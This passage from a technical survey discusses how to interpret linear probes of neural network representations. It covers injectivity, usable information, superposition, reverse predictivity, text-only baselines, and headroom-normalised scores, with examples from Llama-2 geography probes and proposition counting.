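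For many language models, injectivity is no longer just an assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it holds with probability one for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and Llama. Take two different prompts $x$ and $x'$, and let $r(x;\theta)$ be the final vector at the last token when the network has weights $\theta$. The proof looks at the squared distance

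$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(x;\theta) - r(x';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The difference between the vectors a model gives two prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, a very smooth kind of function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. Gradient descent preserves this, since a training step can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

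The theorem requires smooth activation functions and a finite number of training steps with step sizes below 1. Its conclusion can fail for contrived weights, such as when two vocabulary items have identical embeddings. In several models, Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found no two identical. They reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens at each position until the network reproduced the stored state.

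The theorem holds both at random initialisation and after training, so the total amount of information cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. A failed probe on a model the theorem covers cannot mean that the information is gone. But the theorem sets no minimum distance between vectors, and the closest two in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were only 0.001 apart. It also doesn't cover the convolutional encoders of Purgał and colleagues, whose pooling step is not smooth.

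### Information that a given probe can use

An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To an eavesdropper without that power, it is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that takes the predictor's limits into account. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted prediction rules, such as all linear probes. Each rule $q$ outputs a probability distribution over the values of $Y$, either after receiving $X$ or after receiving nothing, written $\varnothing$. Then

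$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q[\varnothing](Y)\big],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here "inf" is the lowest average loss that the permitted rules can reach. The usable information is the amount by which this loss falls when the rules receive $X$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the mutual information.

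Linear regression is another special case. Let each rule predict a normal distribution with variance ½ whose mean is a linear function of $X$. The log loss is then the squared error plus a constant. Without $X$, the best rule predicts the mean of $Y$, and its squared error is the variance of $Y$. The difference is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \text{mean squared error} = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

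If quantifier counts have a variance of 4 and the best linear probe has a mean squared error of 1, the usable information is 3 and $R^2$ is 0.75. So the $R^2$ of a linear probe already measures usable information, as a fraction of the variance.

Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. Decrypting a message increases usable information, as do the layers of ResNet-50, where Alain and Bengio's linear probes became more accurate with depth. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear rules, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a related measure that depends on how much data the probe learns from.

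I find this a convincing reply to the claim that probing can only teach us about language, but it means we can't say how much information about quantifiers an embedding contains until we specify which probes are permitted. The support vector machines and the six-layer probes that Purgał and colleagues used measure different quantities, so their scores are not comparable even on the same embeddings.

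### Fitting any labels with enough coordinates

Restricting the probe to a weighted sum does not prevent it from memorising. Take $n$ representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with $d$ coordinates each, and label each one $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. A linear probe reproduces all the labels if

$$w^\top h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n .$$

These are $n$ equations with $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant. Suppose $d \ge n-1$ and the points are in general position, which here means that no flat subspace of fewer than $n-1$ dimensions contains them all (three points aren't on one line, four aren't in one plane). The equations are then independent and have a solution for every choice of labels. The plane $w^\top h + b = 0$, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, separates the points according to their coin-flip labels. The same argument applies to numerical labels,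 so a linear regression can reach an $R^2$ of 1 on any numbers assigned to these points.

In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three such points under all eight labellings. If four points are at the corners of a square, a line can separate them under 14 of the 16 labellings, all but the two in which adjacent corners always have different labels. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit exactly half of all labellings of $2(d+1)$ points, provided that no $d+1$ of them lie in a common hyperplane. With a 128-coordinate embedding, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of 129 formulas and half of the labellings of 258.

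When a probe is fitted to few examples, a perfect score on those examples is therefore no evidence that the representation encodes the property. Testing the probe on held-out data reveals the problem, because a probe fitted to labels chosen by coin toss will be right only about half the time on new inputs.

### Random features and new inputs

A probe can also succeed on held-out data without the network having learned anything about the property. Suppose that every coordinate of a representation is a random function of the input, like the output of a neuron with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use the classical theory of random features to show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, some linear probe predicts $k$ properties with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ over the whole distribution of inputs,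 as long as

$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

$K$ limits the size of the random functions, and $B$ measures how complicated the properties are when built out of such functions. In the proof, each property is a weighted average over all the random functions. The $d$ functions in the network are a sample of these, so they estimate the average with an expected squared error that falls as $1/d$. With one property, $K = 1$, $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 800 coordinates, a common size for a network layer.

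How worrying this is depends on $B$. For a smooth property, such as the position of an object in a picture, $B$ may be modest. But replacing one character can turn a conjunction into a disjunction, and for a property that changes so abruptly, $B$ could be so large that the bound is useless in practice. The proposition also shows only that a good probe exists, and finding it takes labelled data. In Kutluozen and colleagues' image experiments, 768 coordinates from an untrained network did not match a trained one. The theory is therefore a reason to test untrained networks, but it can't predict their scores.

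### Predicting the representation from the properties

Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a high $R^2$ is compatible with two very different representations. The probed properties may account for most of the variation in the vectors, or they may be recoverable from vectors that vary mostly for other reasons. The first case is what they call a linear world model. If $z(x)$ lists the properties of input $x$, the definition is

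$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(x)\tilde z(x)^\top\big] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon(x)\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 \lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\tilde z$ contains the properties, rescaled to have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation with each other. The vector $\mu$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is everything in the representation that is uncorrelated with the properties. The properties account for a variance of $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W$. When $\sigma^2$ is small, little else in the representation varies.

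They propose three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the representation from the properties:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{A,c}\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - A z(x) - c\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

Imagine a representation with 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, two of which copy two properties while the other 98 have nothing to do with them. An ordinary, "forward" probe reads both properties perfectly, but the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02. A few properties can never account for all the variation in a representation that varies in many directions, so this score needs a ceiling. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), then $r$ linearly independent properties can reach at most

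$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

Spectral concentration tests whether the properties line up with the leading components. It is the average

$$SC = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i^2 ,$$

where $\rho_i^2$ is the share of the $i$-th component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains. The last diagnostic is out-of-distribution generalisation: researchers fit a forward probe under one condition and compute its ordinary $R^2$ under another.

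A simulation shows how far these scores can diverge. Kutluozen and colleagues drew two numbers at random, turned them into 256 random cosine waves and fed the waves to a small network with 1,024 outputs. They trained two versions of the network to make the original numbers linearly readable, one with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one without, and left a third version untrained. For the last column of the table, they fitted the probe to points near the centre of the range and tested it on points further out.

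| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | $R^2$ on outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The forward probe doesn't distinguish the three networks. Weight decay probably matters because reading a number from a direction with little variance requires large output weights. Penalising those weights pushes the numbers into the directions with the most variance. The two numbers were the training target here. If even a trained property can leave a fifth of the variance unexplained, we should expect properties that weren't in the labels to explain less of it.

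### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on real models by drawing 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, with people and animals at known positions. Linear probes on six pretrained vision transformers recovered the 12 position coordinates with a forward $R^2$ of 0.86–0.91. The reverse $R^2$ was much lower, at 0.17–0.26, but still above the 0.02–0.03 of untrained copies. For DINOv3-B/16, an image model that Meta trained without labels, the reverse $R^2$ in one style was 35% of its ceiling, compared with 5% for the untrained copy.

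Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher forward scores (0.86 for the smallest, 0.91 for the largest) but lower reverse scores (0.26 and 0.17). Positions were easier to read from the larger models but accounted for a smaller share of their variance. Probes on DINOv3-B/16 carried over partly from one drawing style to the other, with the correlation between predicted and true positions falling from 0.91 to 0.65.

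Face photographs from the CelebA dataset gave similar results. Forty yes-or-no attributes accounted for 28–36% of the ceiling in pretrained models and 7–11% in untrained ones.

Simpler images reversed the pattern. On dSprites, where each image shows one plain shape, the forward probe did better on pretrained DINOv3-B/16 than on the untrained copy (0.42 against 0.16), but the reverse $R^2$ was 0.09 for the pretrained model and 0.61 for the untrained one. When an image contains a single object on an empty background, the object's position and size determine much of the pixel variation, so a network that barely transforms its input gets a high reverse score without learning anything. In two of six comparisons on such datasets, the way the properties were written as numbers also determined whether the pretrained or the untrained model scored higher.

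A low reverse $R^2$ isn't a strong objection to a claim about an untrained property either. The number of quantifiers in a formula is a single quantity, so its reverse $R^2$ cannot exceed the share of variance in the largest principal component. An encoder trained on six logical tasks also has to store a lot of other information. A low-variance direction can still matter, because a later layer can amplify it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores underrate properties stored in such directions, and they do not expect general-purpose encoders to be linear world models. The reverse score does test the common assumption that a successful probe has found one of the main axes along which the network arranges its inputs.

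### What a linear probe can miss

Suppose that a network stores three yes-or-no features $z_1, z_2, z_3$ in a single number, $z_1 + 2z_2 + 4z_3$. Each of the eight combinations gives a different number, so the number determines all three features. For example, 5 means that the first and third features are present and the second is absent. Because the representation has only one coordinate, a linear probe is just a cut-off on this number. A cut-off at 4 reads $z_3$ perfectly, because $z_3$ is present exactly when the number is 4 or more. But $z_1$ is present exactly when the number is odd, and no cut-off classifies more than five of the eight cases correctly.

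The encoding in this example is itself linear, since each feature adds a fixed amount. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate linear representation from linear accessibility. In a linear representation, each feature $j$ has a direction $a_j$ and the vector is the sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$. A feature is linearly accessible if some probe vector $b_i$ recovers it. The probe's output is

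$$b_i^\top \sum_j z_j a_j = z_i\, b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\, b_i^\top a_j ,$$

and the last sum is interference from the other features. Interference is hard to avoid in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has coordinates. Superposition can work because only a few features are active in any one input.

Let $m$ be the number of features and $s$ the largest number active at once. Nonlinear decoding can recover all the features from on the order of $s\log(m/s)$ coordinates. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of $\frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac{m}{s}$ coordinates if it has to work for every possible combination of active features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million features, of which 100 are active. The formulas then give about 920 coordinates for nonlinear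 decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding, while a typical transformer has 4,096.

These figures set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, and the second one covers the worst case. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt d$. If the overlaps of $s$ active features all push the probe the same way, they add up to $s/\sqrt d$, and keeping that small takes a $d$ proportional to $s^2$. In a typical input, some push up and others down, so the total is closer to $\sqrt{s/d}$ and a $d$ proportional to $s$ is enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes this precise. Without noise, and with random directions, all $m$ features are readable to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

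$$d \ge \frac{2s}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

For 100 active features out of a million, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 15,300 coordinates, not much below 20,000. But a researcher with one probe needs only one feature to be readable, and setting $m$ to 1 lowers the bound to about 4,200, close to the size of a real model. The bound is also cautious, and it assumes that the probe uses the feature's own direction, whereas a fitted probe could do better. Superposition on this scale therefore may or may not prevent a linear probe from working in a language model.

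Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with known features, fitting probes on some combinations of active features and scoring them on others. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in the fitting data, a probe for feature 1 may rely on feature 2 and fail when only one of them is active. With up to 500 features, linear probes scored 0.83 on new combinations, and a nonlinear method scored 0.92. The nonlinear method learned the feature directions, then searched for the few active features behind each vector. When given the true directions, it scored about 0.97. With thousands of features, it no longer learned the directions well and scored below the linear probe.

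On real activations, the difference nearly vanished. Across eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear method averaged 95.8% and linear probes on the raw activations averaged 95.6%. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so these results provide little evidence about new combinations. But on ordinary held-out tests of fairly obvious properties, superposition seems to reduce a linear probe's performance very little.

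Some properties have no single direction. In examples that Lee and colleagues list from earlier studies, days of the week and months lie on circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, numbers form a spiral in GPT-J and other models, and a small recurrent network stores token positions in nested, onion-like layers. If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle, a linear regression from the two coordinates to the day's number, 1 to 7, reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.66, because day 7 lies next to day 1. Seven yes-or-no probes, one for each day, would all be perfect, so a poor score can come from how the researcher turned the property into a number.

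### The case for linear probes

Linear probes miss a lot, but the best argument against always using a stronger probe is that the network's own parts also begin by taking weighted sums. Garg and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. A linear probe approximates what such a neuron could do, whereas a six-layer probe may find information that the rest of the network cannot extract.

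In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that if a transformer reads a feature through a linear map, the feature must occupy the same subspace in every context. The output weights and the part of attention that copies information between tokens both apply linear maps to the representation. When such a map reads a feature as $w^\top h$, only the component of $h$ along $w$ can affect the result.

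The theorem assumes that a linear map can decode the feature, so it does not show that networks pass on all their features in this form. Transformers also contain layers of neurons that each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, and by combining their outputs, several neurons can read a circle or resolve interference. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out the kind of iterative decoding that superposition requires. The theorem also does not apply to a property that the network never reads.

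An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports the underlying idea better than the theorem does. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. It answered about 95% of new problems correctly, yet a linear probe on the same representations got only about 20%. In some runs with different random seeds, the representations of the numbers formed a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. So when a nonlinear component reads a representation, the information may or may not take a linear form, and a linear probe can miss even the answer the network was trained to give.

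The same effect may explain some of the connective probe's errors on Purgał and colleagues' embeddings, since their probes did better on encoders trained with one-layer classifiers.

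## Comparison with the input: how much the text already gives away

A probe may succeed only because the input's wording reveals the property. To check for this, researchers predict the same property directly from simple features of the input, such as its length or the words it contains, and measure how much better the probe does with the network's representation.

For text, a common baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count how often each word or short run of words occurs and give less weight to those that occur in most texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used this baseline to check probes for the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require. The probes reached 90% accuracy and the baseline reached 73%, while guessing would give 16.7%. Wording alone therefore accounted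 for about three-quarters of the probes' advantage over chance.

Sometimes a probe does only slightly better than a TF-IDF classifier trained on the text alone. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On sycophantic responses, the TF-IDF classifier's AUC was only 0.01–0.03 lower than the probe's for the model Gemma-3-12B and 0.03–0.08 lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

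*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority-class baseline and the strongest text-only classifier. The rule uses the score from the probe's best layer, which can favour the probe because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, unless the layer is chosen on separate data.

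### Subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide what a representation adds. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself does not determine it.

Suppose one word in ten is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, and all other words have a single part of speech. A baseline given the word but not its sentence is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that a probe given only the representation is right about all the ambiguous words and guesses the rest, with a third of its guesses correct. It scores 40%. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gives −55 points, even though the representation distinguishes nouns from verbs in every case where the word alone does not.

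Conditional probing gives the probe both sources at once. With $B$ for the baseline's vector and $\phi(X)$ for the representation, the score is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]),$$

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and the zeros fill the empty place. In the example, this is 100 − 95 = 5 points. If performance is the negative log loss, the difference estimates the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline.

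Hewitt and colleagues compared subtraction with conditioning on two language models, using fixed word embeddings as the baseline. Measured by subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and its second added 0.16. Measured by conditioning, they added 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost about half as much as subtraction suggested. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditioning showed that only the part already available in the word embeddings fades.

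### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A gain over the baseline still has no natural scale. An extra 0.3 of $R^2$ is a lot if the input allows only 0.33 more, and not much if it allows 0.9. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measures a probe's score against two reference points. (This is Pranjal Garg, not the Garg who worked on superposition with Kleinberg and Peng.)

Let $T$ be the property, $I$ the full input and $O$ a restricted part or summary of the input that the researcher declares in advance. The floor and the ceiling are

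$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in $T$ once $O$ is known. The floor is thus the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from $I$. Their difference, $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$, is the headroom. If the probe scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

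$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\Delta}.$$

A probe cannot score above the ceiling, because the network computes its representation from $I$ alone, but it can score below the floor if the representation has lost some of the information in $O$.

Garg first tried this on an artificial task where both reference points can be calculated exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect, such as trials of one drug. Each simulated example has 32 studies, and study $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures how noisy the estimate is. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that no study reports. The best weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and the sum of the weights, $S_1$, measures the studies' combined precision.

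Small transformers received the estimates and sampling variances and learned to predict the average effect. Neither $S_1$ nor $\tau^2$ was a label, but both help with the task. In the largest transformer, with 794,000 parameters, a probe for $\log S_1$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.64. On data with noisier studies, $R^2$ fell to 0.40 and the transformer's prediction error rose twelvefold, but the reference points suggest that the representation had not broken down. Here $O$ is the set of sampling variances.

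| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the original data, the share is (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78. On the noisier data, it is (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The noisier data contain less information about $S_1$, but the representation kept about as large a share of it as before. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this. With linear predictors throughout, the gain from adding the representation to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the room for improvement also halved.

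The linear version also shows a weakness of the method: underestimating the ceiling makes a representation look better than it is. On the original data, a linear predictor gets only 0.63 from the full input, while the exact value is 0.82. With 0.63 as the ceiling, the share recovered becomes 0.95. Outside simulations, nobody knows the exact ceiling.

The transformer's error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$, so a stable share doesn't mean that the transformer performed well on the new data, either. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the noisier studies contain less information about $\tau^2$, but Garg does not calculate how much.

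The method can also turn very different scores into similar results. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity truly varies between cells. The probe reached 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. A technical feature of the measurements, sequencing depth, gave floors of 0.60 and 0.13 on its own, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom in the first dataset and 52% in the second.

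In another test, Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tabular data, to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule, then probed it for each level separately. The probes scored 0.56 and 0.66. Coarse descriptions of the molecule gave floors of 0.39 and 0.50, and adding its detailed geometry gave ceilings of 0.63 and 0.69. The probes thus covered 69% and 82% of the range between floor and ceiling, even though fine-tuning had used only the gap as a label.

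### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Suppose $T$ depends on $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$, and the rest of the input, $X$, provides evidence about $Z$. In the meta-analysis, $Z$ is $\tau^2$ and $X$ is the set of estimates. The best possible prediction of $T$ from $O$ can change when $X is added. The headroom is the variance of that change divided by the variance of $T$, so it is zero when adding $X$ leaves the prediction unchanged.

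One possible reason is that $T$ barely depends on $Z$, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. If a change of one unit in $Z$ changes $T$ by at most $L(O)$, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

For example, if 32 studies all have sampling variances of about 10 and $\tau^2$ is at most 0.1, $S_1$ always lies between 3.17 and 3.20. The sampling variances then predict $S_1$ almost entirely, so the floor is nearly as high as the ceiling.

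The alternative is weak identification, where $T$ may depend strongly on $Z$ but $X$ says little about it. If $Z$ can move $T$ by at most $M$, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where $I(X;Z \mid O)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ once $O$ is known, measured with natural logarithms. When two very noisy studies disagree, for instance, it is hard to tell whether their true effects differ. In such cases, the ceiling falls towards the floor.

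On the noisier data, the headroom shrank by about 0.44. The ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08, so weak identification was the main cause.

### Place names and coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and fitted ridge regressions from the representation of each name's last token to latitude and longitude. On held-out places, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. They fitted similar regressions for places within the United States and New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

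Garg computed baselines for these probes by counting every sequence of two to four characters in each name. A name's spelling reveals a lot about location, most obviously through the language the name comes from. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", which leaves the state in the text. They also noticed that the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country, which would make the words "railway station" a clue to location by themselves.

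| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share of headroom (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

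Headroom has a slightly different meaning here, because the name is the model's whole input. A regression fitted to the names of other places could not locate Timbuktu from its name, though a person with an atlas could. These floors measure what a predictor can learn from the probe's training examples, and the headroom measures what the model adds from its much larger training. Garg set the ceilings to 1 for lack of a way to estimate them, which can only lower a positive share. The shares are approximate, because a better text-only predictor would raise the floors.

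For world places, spelling explains about two-thirds of the raw score, but the probes recover most of the rest. For New York City, the smaller model scores below the floor, and the larger one falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29–0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's improvement as a sign that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of cities. The improvement could equally mean that larger models make better use of the borough names and numbers in the text. Garg's floors could use nonlinear predictors while the published probes were linear, but this difference does not explain the result, because Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes scored even lower on New York, at 0.20 and 0.31.

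A probe can score well above the floor even if the model has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the possibility that the model stores only which country a place is in, and that the probe learns from its labels where each country lies. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that predicting the average position of the correct country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

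Barenholtz also tried a baseline of static word vectors, such as fastText's, which reflect which words tend to occur near each other. The average of the vectors for the words in a place name predicted its coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reached 0.79, level with the language model Pythia-2.8B but below the 0.89–0.90 of Llama-2-7B on the same places. The gap was larger in median error, which was 2,448 km for the article vectors and 758 km for Llama-2. The article vectors had an advantage, since matching a name to its article settles which place the name refers to.

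Leaving whole regions out of the probe's training data makes it harder for the probe to rely on country labels. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the share from 0.07 to 0.16–0.17, and the probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation did worse than predicting the mean.

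Another of Barenholtz's tests shows that Llama-2-7B does hold some geographic information finer than the country. He removed from the model's representations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted new probes to the remainder. Their correlations with latitude and longitude within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, well above those of the original probe. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. An ordinary probe largely misses this finer information because getting the country right reduces its error far more. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy does not establish that language models have world models, but he does not claim that they lack them.

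### Reading a user's age or gender from a conversation

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations, and took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated their conversations by playing users with given attributes. Garg fitted a classifier to the words and character sequences of the same conversations. In the table, Chen and colleagues applied the "reading" probes after a prompt asking the model about the user, and the "control" probes at the end of the user's message. The last column gives the text classifier's accuracy when Garg fitted it to GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's.

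| Attribute | Text floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Text floor across sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the confidence interval of its floor, and every control probe scores below its floor. With so little headroom, the normalized scores are nearly useless. For age, where the headroom is 0.02, one percentage point changes the score by half. The lower accuracy across sources suggests that some of the signal came from the writing style of the model that played the user.

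This criticism applies more to the dataset than to the claim. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to display the attributes, so a model that represented its user in detail could hardly have scored higher. Testing for such a representation would require conversations whose wording does not reveal those attributes. Some published probes for Othello boards and for the truth of statements did score far above Garg's floors.

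### Counting propositions in a sentence

Counts are especially easy to predict from the text, because longer texts usually contain more of everything. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) probed sentence embeddings for the number of propositions, the smallest self-contained units of meaning. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two, one about her birth and one about the prizes. Their study is the closest recent parallel to counting quantifiers in a formula. Both use linear regression to predict a count from a frozen encoder's output.

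Li and colleagues used 6,093 Wikipedia sentences in which three annotators had marked the propositions. They fitted ridge regressions to 5,062 of the sentences and tested on 539. They compared three encoders: MiniLM, a 2021 model with 22 million parameters, and two Qwen3 models from 2025 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Their main score was the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the true counts. They also computed it after removing the part of each ranking that token count explains. As a stricter check, they used 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, and measured how often the probe predicted a higher count for the sentence with more propositions.

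| Predictor | Correlation | Correlation controlling for length | Same-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B probe | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 4B probe | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | about 0 | cannot order them |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Predicate count | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

CPIDR estimates the number of propositions from parts of speech, and the predicate count adds up finite verbs and nouns that describe events. Both were designed for this kind of counting, yet neither beats chance once length is fixed.

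On the raw correlation, counting tokens beats both Qwen3 probes and nearly matches MiniLM, but all three probes still add something. The length-controlled correlation shows how much, through a standard identity for linear regression:

$$R^2_{O,H} = R^2_O + (1 - R^2_O)\, r^2_{\text{partial}} .$$

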